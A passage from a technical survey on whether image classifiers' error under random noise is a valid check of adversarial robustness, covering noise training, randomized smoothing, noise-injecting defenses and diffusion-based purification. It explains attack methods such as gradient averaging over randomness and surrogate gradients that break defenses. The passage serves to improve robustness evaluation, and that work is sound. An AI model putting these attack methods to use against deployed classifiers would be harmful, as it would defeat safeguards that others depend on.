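Noise training raised accuracy by 27 to 29 points on the pictures in memory but by only 3 to 5 points on the files. The gain was smaller on the files because they combine noise with JPEG compression, which works on small blocks of pixels and rounds off fine detail, so noise that was independent from pixel to pixel no longer is. The classifier had learned to ignore independent noise, and much of that skill did not carry over to the compressed noise, even though the two look almost the same to a person. Compression alone was not the cause, since the noise-trained classifier was more accurate than the ordinary one on pictures damaged only by JPEG compression, at 63.6% against 56.2%.

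Adding compressed noise to the check would be useless if robust classifiers failed it along with noise-trained ones, and the available evidence is not encouraging. Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained networks on a hundred ImageNet classes and chose the perturbation budget that worked best on damaged images. Average accuracy over 15 types of damage rose only from 47.5% to 48.4%. They also cite earlier work in which adversarially trained ImageNet models did no better than ordinary ones on such images. These averages cover much more than noise, so they don't settle whether robust classifiers would pass. Once the test became standard, designers could also compress their noisy training images, and their classifiers might then pass too.

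The JPEG result is more useful for diagnosis. If a defense has much lower error on noisy images held in memory but loses most of that gain after the images are lightly compressed, the tester should suspect that the classifier has learned the noise itself. Testing on CIFAR-10-C doesn't reveal this drop, because its images are stored without lossy compression.

### How much robustness noise training gives

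Ford and colleagues could reasonably treat noise-trained classifiers as support for their argument. Noise training improved robustness to attack, as expected from the link between noise error and adversarial distance. The trained classifiers also still misclassified many noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 labeled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, test accuracy was 62.2%. Designers therefore cannot simply train noise error away, and a tester who required near-zero noise error would not be fooled by noise training.

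However, that demand is too strict for real defenses. Suppose a designer claims 70% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the boundaries are flat, the robust 70% of images should produce almost no errors under noise at σ = 0.15, but the other 30% may produce any number. The claim therefore implies a noise accuracy of about 70% or more, and the noise-trained network meets this with 77.5%. Its errors under noise would refute only a claim of robust accuracy above about 77%.

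The best case for noise training comes from Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They trained networks to decide whether a curve in a 60 by 60 pixel image crosses itself. The images were generated and labeled automatically, so the network could train on 66 million of them without seeing one twice. It reached 98.75% accuracy on clean images, but PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%. Training with noise of level 0.08 raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.84%. The remaining errors were mostly on images that people also find hard, where the curve nearly touches itself or barely crosses.

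So with enough data, noise training can be a good defense against small changes. But the budget of 0.15 was modest. At σ = 0.08, a flat boundary at that distance produces a noise error of 3%, so the classifier didn't need the extremely low noise error that larger budgets require. Kindermans and Staats also found that defending gets harder with more pixels. At 120 by 120 pixels, accuracy was 96.50% at a budget of 0.15 but 88.52% at 0.30. A budget of 0.30 at that size allows the same change per pixel as 0.15 on the smaller images. They note that noise training had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and attribute this partly to having less data and to photographs whose correct label is unclear.

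With ordinary amounts of data, noise training can fail completely. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports tests of two systems that detect defects in photographs of products and materials. Both were trained with noise levels up to 0.1, then attacked with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, or about 0.008. AUC is the chance that a system rates a random defective item as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing gives 50%. Average AUC over four kinds of item fell from 99.2% to 0.45% for one system and from 97.8% to 2.7% for the other. The attack reversed nearly every comparison, even though the strongest training noise was more than ten times the attacker's limit per pixel.

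The largest recent comparison supports the same asymmetry. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven image datasets with 13 methods, including training on Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise. They measured accuracy under four attacks and probabilistic robustness, which is the chance that a classifier labels a randomly changed image correctly. Adversarial training generally improved both. The methods aimed at random changes, including noise training, kept higher clean accuracy but gave less robustness to attack. In most cases adversarial training also did better on the random changes, which seems to contradict Ford's results for noise. But Zhang and colleagues define probabilistic robustness within a small region around the image, while the noise check uses changes many times larger than an attacker's. Noise training may well have an advantage only for those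 larger changes.

### The rule against training on the check

In their 2019 advice on evaluating defenses, Carlini and colleagues recommended random noise, random rotations and shifts, and a set of common image corruptions as tests for defenses that claim to improve robustness in general. They said designers should not train on these tests directly, because that "would counter their intended purpose". As with any indirect measure, low noise error is evidence of a large adversarial distance only if the designer had no easier way to produce it.

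The rule against training on noise has to cover every kind of independent pixel noise, not just the Gaussian noise in the test, because a classifier trained on one kind also gets better at handling others. A reviewer also needs the training code to check whether the designer followed the rule, since the noise results alone may look the same either way.

The rule against training on noise makes little sense for some defenses, because noise is part of their design. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed Gaussian data augmentation as a defense, arguing that random noise explores many directions around each image and smooths the classifier's confidence, with practically no overhead. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injects noise that copies the pattern of a network's internal responses to altered images. Against attacks with full access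 to the network, patterns derived from Gaussian noise gave about as much robustness as patterns derived from attacks. The comparison also included plain noise training, but tested it only under attack, so it doesn't show whether error under random noise would have ranked the methods correctly.

Testers can solve part of this problem with a better baseline. If a defense combines noise training with something else, they can train the undefended classifier on the same noise and compare it with the defense. Any further drop in noise error must come from the other part of the defense. Ford and colleagues had such a classifier in their ImageNet experiment, but they used it only to show that noise error could fall.

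When noise training is the whole defense, this baseline is identical to the defended classifier, so comparing the two provides no information. The designer then has to rely on adaptive attacks or on a proof of robustness. A proof is possible if the classifier's prediction is also a vote over many noisy copies of each input.

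## Defenses that rely on randomness

Randomized smoothing turns low noise error into a proof of robustness. It builds a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary network, the base classifier f. To label an image x, g adds fresh Gaussian noise of level σ to each of many copies of x, runs f on them and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the outcome of this vote. Let p be the probability that f gives the top label to a noisy copy of x. If p is more than one half, g gives the same label to every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

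R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

This distance R is the certified radius. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design. Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same method. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is the largest anyone can prove without knowing more about f.

### Why the half-space formula returns

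Suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies then moves by δ too. We know that f gives the top label to a share p of the original cloud, and we want to know how small that share could become in the moved cloud. The worst possible f puts its errors where the moved cloud is densest compared with the original one. At a point whose displacement from x is z, the ratio of the two densities is

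exp( (δ·z − ½‖δ‖²) / σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The worst error set is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Since f errs on a share 1 − p of the original cloud, that boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the image toward it by ‖δ‖ leaves f with the top label on a share

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

of the moved cloud. The share stays above one half, and the vote stays the same, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example above, a change of length 0.5 can lower the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of length 1 can lower it to 63%.

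The certified radius is the half-space formula in different notation. If the top label is correct, the noise error μ is 1 − p, and d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) becomes σΦ⁻¹(p). For an ordinary network, the formula estimates the distance to the nearest error and can be too high or too low. For the smoothed classifier, it is a guaranteed minimum, because a half-space is the worst case for the vote. When f has a flat boundary, noise is equally likely to push an image on the boundary to either side, so f and g are the same classifier and R is the exact distance for both.

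The half-space was the best case in the isoperimetric inequality because it keeps the typical noisy image as far from an error as possible. It is the worst case for the vote because all of f's errors lie on one side, so moving the image in that direction helps an attacker as much as possible.

### Only the vote has the guarantee

The artificial classifier with a tiny pocket of errors near every clean image shows how much f and g can differ. An attacker can always fool f, but noise almost never lands in the pocket, so the pocket has no effect on the vote. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, all labeled correctly, the smoothed classifier g has a certified radius of about 1.9.

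The noise check would wrongly pass this base classifier, but its low error under noise is a sound reason to trust the smoothed classifier. A real network is less extreme, but the distinction still matters because an operator who certifies a system with the vote and then runs the base classifier f once per image to save time loses the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues cite the paper by Ford's group among earlier works that treat robustness to noise as a stand-in for robustness to attack. Their own method uses robustness to noise to build a new classifier that is robust to attack.

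The average noise error over a test set doesn't determine how many images g can certify. Suppose two base classifiers both have an average noise error of 25% at σ = 0.5. If the first has an error of 25% on every image, every certified radius is 0.34, and no image is certified at a budget of 0.5. If the second has no errors on half of the images and an error of 50% on the rest, half of the images are certified at that budget. Certification therefore requires estimating p separately for each image.

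### Certified accuracy and its cost

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the tester counts labels on a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound. The usual number is 10,000 to 100,000 copies per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), whereas the noise check needs one. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each took more than 1,500 hours on graphics processors, or nearly two minutes per image.

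The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.1, that limit is 0.38, and smoothing cannot certify any image at a budget of 0.5. Larger noise raises the limit but also hides more of the picture. The ImageNet results that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 show both effects. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size:

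| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of g | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Researchers have since raised certified accuracy mostly by making the base classifier more accurate in noise. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, list adversarial training, new training losses and ensembles of networks, and credit a large further gain to putting a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier. Some such help is essential, since Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy falls sharply if the base classifier is trained only on clean images. The formula implies this drop, because a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires a noise error below 2.3% on the image being certified.

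Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with nearly a tenth of the computation and without training the network on noise. They run the network once per image, replace most of it with a linear approximation around that image, and derive p from the approximation. Their confidence bound covers sampling error but not the gap between the approximation and the real network. The approximation assumes small noise, whereas noise of level 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28. Han and colleagues had found that such a linear approximation becomes less accurate as σ grows. Like distances from the half-space formula, the radii that Lin and colleagues call formal guarantees are only as reliable as the approximation behind them.

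The guarantee is also less suited to ℓ∞ attacks than to ℓ2 attacks, because it holds in the ℓ2 norm. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

Researchers disagree about whether smoothing gets harder for larger images. Cohen and colleagues point out that the formula for R doesn't contain the number of dimensions n, and that larger images stay recognizable at higher noise levels. Xia and colleagues cite an upper bound on R that includes a factor of 1/√n, which shrinks as n grows. The full bound is 5/√n times the radius of a ball that holds roughly a share p of the noise. For Gaussian noise that radius is about σ√n, so the bound is about 5σ for any n. It shrinks only if σ falls as the image grows, as in Xia and colleagues' illustration, which sets σ to 1/√n.

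### Noise injection without a proof

Many other defenses add noise to the input or inside the network but don't certify robustness. Their designers hope the noise will disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen change. The noise check needs care with these defenses because their classifiers always face noise, even on clean images.

Suppose a defense adds Gaussian noise of level τ to its input, and a tester adds independent noise of level σ. The variances of independent normal numbers add up, so the network receives noise of level √(τ² + σ²). With τ = 0.25 and σ = 0.1, that is 0.27. The tester has raised the noise by less than a tenth and can expect hardly any additional errors. Under the half-space model, the noise error of a single run is

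Φ( −d / √(τ² + σ²) )

This gives the following values for the distances d = 0.23 and d = 0.47 used earlier:

| Tester's noise σ | No defense, d = 0.23 | τ = 0.25, d = 0.23 | τ = 0.25, d = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 23% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 31% | 16% |

Between σ = 0 and σ = 0.2, the undefended classifier's error rises by 12 points. With injected noise, it rises by about 6 points if the decision boundary has not moved and by 4 if its distance from the inputs has doubled. Both defended curves look flat, so a flat curve is not evidence of robustness. The two defenses differ in absolute error. At σ = 0.2, the one that only adds noise makes nearly twice as many errors as the undefended classifier, while the one that doubles the distance makes far fewer.

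Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, analyze a one-dimensional example in which the same mistake is possible with accuracy under attack. The inputs of two classes are normally distributed around −1 and +1 with standard deviation 1, and the classifier looks only at the sign. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation τ. For τ = 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

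| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise added, classifier refitted | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Refitted, with a majority vote | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The noise lowers accuracy under attack from 69% to 61% because it causes more errors than it prevents, although it seems to help a little in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness. The vote then removes the injected noise and returns exactly the undefended classifier, as smoothing does when the boundary is flat.

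The vote also affects the noise check. Under the half-space model, a vote over many runs has a noise error of Φ(−d/σ), the same as the undefended classifier. For d = 0.23 and σ = 0.2, this is 12%, compared with 23% for a single run. A designer who replaces one run with a vote could therefore cut noise error by almost half without moving any errors further from the clean image. Comparing the vote with the undefended classifier would show that the defense gives no improvement under noise.

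The tester should run the system that the designer claims is robust, with its noise on and the number of votes it uses in practice. Turning the noise off tests a different classifier. If the designer trained the network on the injected noise, as most do, the undefended baseline should be trained the same way but run without the noise.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that defenses of this kind give almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network is trained with the same perturbations, which explains why designers train on the noise. When they added noise to a network's weights only at test time, a level of 0.01 gave no robustness, and 0.02 reduced its accuracy to chance. When they also trained the network with the noise, it could tolerate a level of 0.07 and became more robust, though it lost some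 clean accuracy.

### Averaging an attack over the randomness

The usual name for the gradient averaging that Athalye and colleagues used against randomized defenses is expectation over transformation (EOT). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m runs at each step of PGD:

x_next = clip( x_now + α · sign( average over m runs of the gradient of L at x_now ) )

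An attack that takes k steps and averages over m runs at each step computes k × m gradients. The averaging may not always be necessary. Gao and colleagues repeated attacks on five older randomized defenses with m = 1. The original attacks had succeeded on every image, and the versions without averaging still succeeded on 96.1% to 100%. For random resizing and padding, 200 steps with one run each worked as well as 1,000 steps with 30 runs each. They explain that the defense makes new random choices at every step, so an attack with many small steps averages over them anyway.

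A test without averaging is therefore still useful if it runs for enough steps. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues as finding that averaging helps only when the noise level is at least 0.5. In its own tests on a defense with a noise level of 0.1, attacks that averaged over five runs were slightly weaker than standard PGD. However, averaging has reduced the accuracy of other defenses at lower noise levels. The safest procedure is to attack each image both with and without averaging, and to count the defense as failing on that image if either attack succeeds.

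Dziedzic and Krishnan tested averaging on RobustNet, which adds noise of level 0.2 before the first convolutional layer and 0.1 before each later one. Averaging over ten runs cut its accuracy by about 10% compared with standard PGD, and further runs reduced it by less and less. They also describe a network that falsely passes the noise check. It compresses the signal in every convolutional layer, and it was robust to Gaussian noise but not to gradient-based attacks. This network has no randomness, so the attacks did not need averaging.

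The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. If a classifier has a 10% chance of error on each run, an attacker who tries 50 harmless variations of an image will almost certainly see an error, even if a majority vote over many runs would classify every variation correctly. *Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore recommends judging a randomized defense by its average output, which it estimates from 150 runs. This is fair if the system itself averages over runs, but a system that decides on a single run does make those chance errors, and an attacker may be able to resubmit the same image until one occurs.

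Attackers who see only the classifier's output scores can also average out the randomness by submitting each image several times. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), such an attack reached a success rate of almost 80% on CIFAR-10 images against an existing random-noise defense. The paper's own defense multiplies the output scores by a random factor. A positive factor never changes which score is highest, so the defense leaves noise error unchanged. The defense is meant only to make errors harder to find from the scores, and the noise check would correctly show that it does not move them.

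### Noise-injecting defenses of 2026

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, published results for noise and for attacks side by side. Their defense adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.032, or τ = 0.18, to each image. It then applies a bilateral filter several times, which smooths an image while keeping its edges sharp. The network both trains and runs with these steps. On CIFAR-10, they measured accuracy under Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.03, or σ = 0.17, and under two ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of about 8/255:

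| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Plain attack | Averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 74.5% | 31.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter only | 69.0% | 60.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise only | 68.5% | 61.3% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise and filter | 67.9% | 59.6% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise and filter, tuned | 67.4% | 60.5% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial training | 71.0% | 57.5% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

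The noise-only network shows the effect of added variance. The tester's noise brings its total noise level to 0.25 instead of 0.18, and it loses only 7 points of accuracy, whereas the undefended network loses 43. Its absolute accuracy is also much higher, so it passes the check properly. But it was trained on noise, and the comparison includes no network trained on noise but run without it, so the pass is weak evidence that injecting noise at test time helps.

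All five defended networks pass the check, with noise accuracies within four points of each other, even though their accuracy under the averaged attack ranges from 1.2% to 40.3%. The filter-only network is a clear false pass because it nearly doubles accuracy in noise but has practically no robustness to attack. The adversarially trained network is the most robust under the averaged attack but has the lowest noise accuracy of the five. A designer could not have used the check on these networks to choose a defense, or even to tell whether one worked.

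The two most robust networks, the tuned combination and the adversarially trained one, had almost the same accuracy under the plain attack, but the tuned combination was nearly ten points behind under the averaged attack. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the averaged attack taking 50 steps instead of 10, since the adversarially trained network has no randomness and still lost 8 points. But the noise-only network lost more than half of its accuracy, so averaging probably mattered as well, even with only two runs per step. More runs might have lowered the figures further. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, with a noise level of 0.32 and a budget of about 4/255, the averaged attack lowered the noise-only network's accuracy only from 38.2% to 36.1%.

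Stalder and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training. Their largest network kept 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the best earlier model in their comparison. Under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise, it kept 73.00%, which is below the earlier model. For their smallest network, noise and filtering raised accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24% under the standard version but only to 62.36% under the averaged one, less than half the gain.

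*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* reports results that seem to favor the noise check, but its accuracies under random noise and under attack come from different networks, and a valid check would have to measure both on the same one. The networks classify small pictures of clothing, and the researchers added noise to their second convolutional layer. Noise with the right pattern of correlations raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 59% to 82%, and accuracy under a strong gradient-based attack from 0% to 33%. For the test in Gaussian noise, the researchers took the pattern from the network's responses to noisy images. For the attack, they took it from responses to attacked images and used four times the variance.

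That study used standard attacks from a software toolbox, and its description of them includes no averaging over the injected noise. Accuracy was 75% under an attack that uses only the network's outputs, much higher than under the gradient-based attack. That may be partly because random outputs make an output-only attack less effective unless it repeats its queries. Adversarial training still worked better, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% at a budget of 0.1.

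*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) makes a stronger claim, for a randomized CIFAR-10 classifier with 86.81% clean accuracy. Under PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and averaging over five runs, accuracy was 76.10% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 82.11% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ∞ figure is higher than any that Stalder and colleagues list, although theirs come from AutoAttack, which is usually harder to withstand than PGD. At the ℓ∞ budget, accuracy was 79.80% with ten steps and fell steadily as the attack took more, which the paper treats as a sign that the gradients are informative.

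The noise check could test this claim with little computation. If the boundaries were flat, a classifier with 82% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 should label at least 80% of images correctly in noise of level 0.25. That is a demanding target, since the CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise of the same level reached only 62.2%. A result far below 80% would mean that either the attack missed nearby errors or the boundaries are not flat, and only further attacks could show which.

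## Defenses that clean the input before classifying it

Purification passes every image through a denoiser, a compressor or a generative model before a classifier labels it. JPEG compression and the guided denoiser, two of the broken ImageNet defenses, were early examples, and neither lowered noise error. Many newer defenses clean the image with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates pictures by removing noise in small steps. Because these models are trained to remove heavy noise, such a defense can lower noise error even if it doesn't stop an attacker.

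### What the check tests when a cleaner comes first

As with the broken ImageNet defenses, the defended system computes f(g(x)), where g cleans the input and f classifies the result. If g is a good denoiser, it turns nearly all noisy images into clean-looking ones, which f labels about as well as any other clean image. The check then mostly measures how well g removes random noise. It provides little information about small changes that g leaves in place, which an attacker can search for.

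The noise check can only go wrong if the cleaner is nonlinear. Suppose the cleaner g multiplies the image by a fixed matrix J, as a simple blur does, and the classifier f has a flat boundary at distance d from the cleaned image, in the direction u. The combined system then also has a flat boundary, at distance d/‖Jᵀu‖ from the original image, and the half-space formula holds for that distance. A blur that halves every movement toward the boundary halves it for both noise and attacks, so the noise check still gives the right answer.

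A denoiser that adapts to the amount of noise can make error under noise an unreliable guide to adversarial robustness. Some classical denoisers describe the image by n coefficients, chosen so that noise of level σ adds independent noise of the same level to each coefficient. They estimate σ from the typical size of the coefficients, then set to zero every coefficient smaller than a multiple of this estimate, such as 4. Suppose most coefficients of a clean image are zero, and a classifier makes an error when a particular one of these zero coefficients rises above 0.23. Without the denoiser, its error under noise is 1% at σ = 0.1 and 12% at σ = 0.2. With the denoiser, noise can cause an error only if it pushes that coefficient above 4σ, so the error is at most Φ(−4), or 0.003%, at every noise level.

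But an attacker can raise that one coefficient to 0.24 and leave the rest at zero. The estimated noise level stays at zero, so the denoiser removes nothing and the classifier makes the error. The adversarial distance is 0.23 with or without the denoiser, and the noise check gives a false pass.

### How DiffPure works

The best-known diffusion-based defense is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built from an existing diffusion model and an ordinary classifier. It starts by adding noise to the image:

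noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is standard normal noise, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, each adding a little new randomness, and the classifier labels the result. There must be enough noise for this process to remove the attacker's change, but not so much that it erases the content of the picture.

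For their main CIFAR-10 test, Nie and colleagues ran the first tenth of the full noising process. With the usual noise schedule, which Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe, α is then about 0.90. Diffusion models normally work with pixel values between −1 and 1, so on the 0-to-1 scale the noise level is

σ = ½ √((1 − α)/α) ≈ 0.17

A tester might well choose this noise level for the check. The noise typically has a length of 9.4, whereas an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74.

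Nie and colleagues argue that the noise masks the attack, and they prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. However, a change of length 1.74 shifts all the noisy copies of an image by about ten standard deviations in one direction, so the noise alone hardly masks the change, and the denoising steps have to remove it.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 78.58% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, they reported 40.93% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They measured accuracy on 512 images per dataset because purification is slow. Both ℓ∞ figures were higher than those of the best comparable adversarially trained models in the study.

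They attacked the whole system, unlike most designers of the broken ImageNet defenses. Storing every denoising step to compute a gradient takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backward through the process. They also ran an attack that uses no gradients, which left 85.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took this as evidence against gradient masking, though an attack can also fail because it is weak. In another test, they attacked the diffusion model alone, trying to make it distort the picture as much as possible. This left 85.04% accuracy. The same kind of attack on the whole system, which looks for a change that survives the cleaning and fools the classifier, was more effective and left 75.91%.

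### Lower figures from stronger attacks

Lee and Kim found that the adjoint method gave poor gradients, because it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. They replaced the denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and computed the gradient directly through it. Their attack took 200 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and averaged over 20 runs at each step. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when they ran PGD with the adjoint method.

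*ADBM* (2024) reports a still lower figure, 45.83%, for a version of DiffPure with a larger classifier:

| Dataset and budget | Nie and colleagues | Lee and Kim | *ADBM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.84% | |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, larger classifier | 71.29% | 51.13% | 45.83% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 78.58% | 79.45% | |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 40.93% | 38.71% | |

The ℓ2 result held up. The ImageNet result fell only slightly, but Lee and Kim used just 20 PGD steps there.

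A later re-evaluation, DiffBreak (Kassis et al., 2025), is harsher. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports its finding that the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapses once the attacker computes correct gradients and the evaluator samples the randomness properly, even if the defense takes a majority vote over several runs.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, asked how much of the remaining robustness comes from the randomness. They fixed the random numbers so that the attacker faced the same deterministic system that later labeled the image. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 71.9% with fresh random numbers and 23.7% with fixed ones. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% under an attack with approximate gradients. They call the lower figures the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking.

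That interpretation is debatable. An attacker who cannot predict the random numbers cannot run this attack, so 23.7% understates the accuracy of a deployed system that draws new ones each time. Their averaged attack, which doesn't need the random numbers, left accuracy at 59.3%. That is well above Lee and Kim's figure, so the attack was probably too weak to resolve the question. But the fixed-number test does show that, for most images, each run of DiffPure has an error within the budget. The errors are in different places from run to run, which makes them hard to hit. Nie and colleagues' own results had already suggested this, since accuracy under attack was only 39.86% when they removed the randomness from the denoising steps.

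### Would DiffPure pass the noise check?

Nie and colleagues don't report DiffPure's error under random noise, and Lee and Kim's main results don't include it either. Yuezhang and Wei tested random noise, but at the scale of the attacker's perturbations, which is much too small for the noise check. We are therefore inferring that DiffPure would pass.

DiffPure's accuracy on clean images supports this inference. DiffPure adds noise to every image, so this accuracy is also that of its denoising steps and classifier on images with noise of level 0.17. Nie and colleagues measured it at 89.0%. At the same noise level, Stalder and colleagues measured 31.9% accuracy for an undefended network and 57.5% for an adversarially trained one. Those networks were also less accurate on clean images, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

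When a tester runs the complete DiffPure, the test noise combines with the noise DiffPure adds. A low level of test noise, such as 0.1, raises the total from 0.17 to only 0.20, so DiffPure would most likely pass clearly. A high level, such as 0.4, raises it to 0.43, about two and a half times what the denoising steps are set to remove. Some of the noise would probably remain, so the result is less certain.

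DiffPure would partly deserve to pass the noise check, since attacks reduce an ordinary classifier to 0% accuracy at this budget and DiffPure keeps more than 40%. But a pass would not support the original claim of 70% robust accuracy. If the boundaries were flat, a noise accuracy near 89% would be equally compatible with robust accuracy of 70%, 47% or 24%, so reviewers in 2022 could not have used the noise check to tell that the reported figure was too high.

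Results for GDMP, another diffusion-based defense, show that clean accuracy after purification tracks robustness poorly. GDMP can steer the cleaned picture toward the input to preserve its content. In Lee and Kim's tests, going from no steering to the strongest steering raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% but lowered accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 38.44% to 6.88%, presumably because steering toward an attacked image also preserves the attack.

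Yuezhang and Wei also found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the originals. Attacked CIFAR-10 images were on average 1.08 from the clean image before purification and 3.64 after it. Purification also moved images with small random noise further away. However, noise of level 0.2 puts an image about 11 from the original, so purification may well bring images from the noise check closer to the original even though it moves attacked images further away.

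### Compression with and without real robustness

Learned compressors are neural networks that encode an image in few bits and then reconstruct it. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested several of them in front of ImageNet classifiers. Some aim only to reproduce the original pixels. Others also aim for realism, which means that they invent plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed it. One compressor, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. These are the accuracies under PGD with gradients through the compressor, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

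| Compressor | No attack | 400 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 71.0% | 0.3% |
| Hyperprior | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.1% | 7.7% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.0% | 19.2% |

Hyperprior's robustness was entirely due to gradient masking. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradient with random numbers, the attack did about as well as before, so the real gradient had been useless to the attack. They then trained a second network to imitate the compressor and took gradients from that network instead. Accuracy fell to 0.98% after ten steps.

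CRDR with high realism seems to have some real robustness. Its accuracy fell from 36.1% at ten steps to 20.8% at 100, but dropped only slightly further, to 19.2%, at 400. At a budget of 16/255, the 400-step attack reduced it to 1.3%, so the gradient was good enough to find errors when the budget allowed larger changes. At 4/255, the imitation network that had exposed Hyperprior was less effective against CRDR than the true gradient. Räber and colleagues still found some signs of masking, since the loss was several times more uneven with CRDR than without it, but this was equally true at both realism settings.

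The noise check might distinguish Hyperprior from CRDR, but Räber and colleagues' main results don't include error rates under noise to confirm this. An attack on the classifier alone reduced Hyperprior's accuracy to 48.8%, so much of the attacker's change survived compression. Heavy noise probably would too, and the check would then probably flag Hyperprior as it flagged JPEG. The same attack lowered CRDR's accuracy only from 61.7% to 59.8%. CRDR discards so much detail that it might also remove much of the noise, and a moderate improvement under noise would be consistent with its moderate robustness. But its accuracy on clean images is already 17 points below Hyperprior's, which would hide part of the improvement.

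### Attacks that survive many different cleaners

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that different cleaners often leave similar errors after purification, so an attacker often doesn't need access to the particular cleaner in use. They attacked a small diffusion-based cleaner that used three denoising steps, averaging the gradient over five runs. They then gave the resulting images to eight other cleaners, including filters, JPEG and five diffusion-based defenses, with the same classifier behind each.

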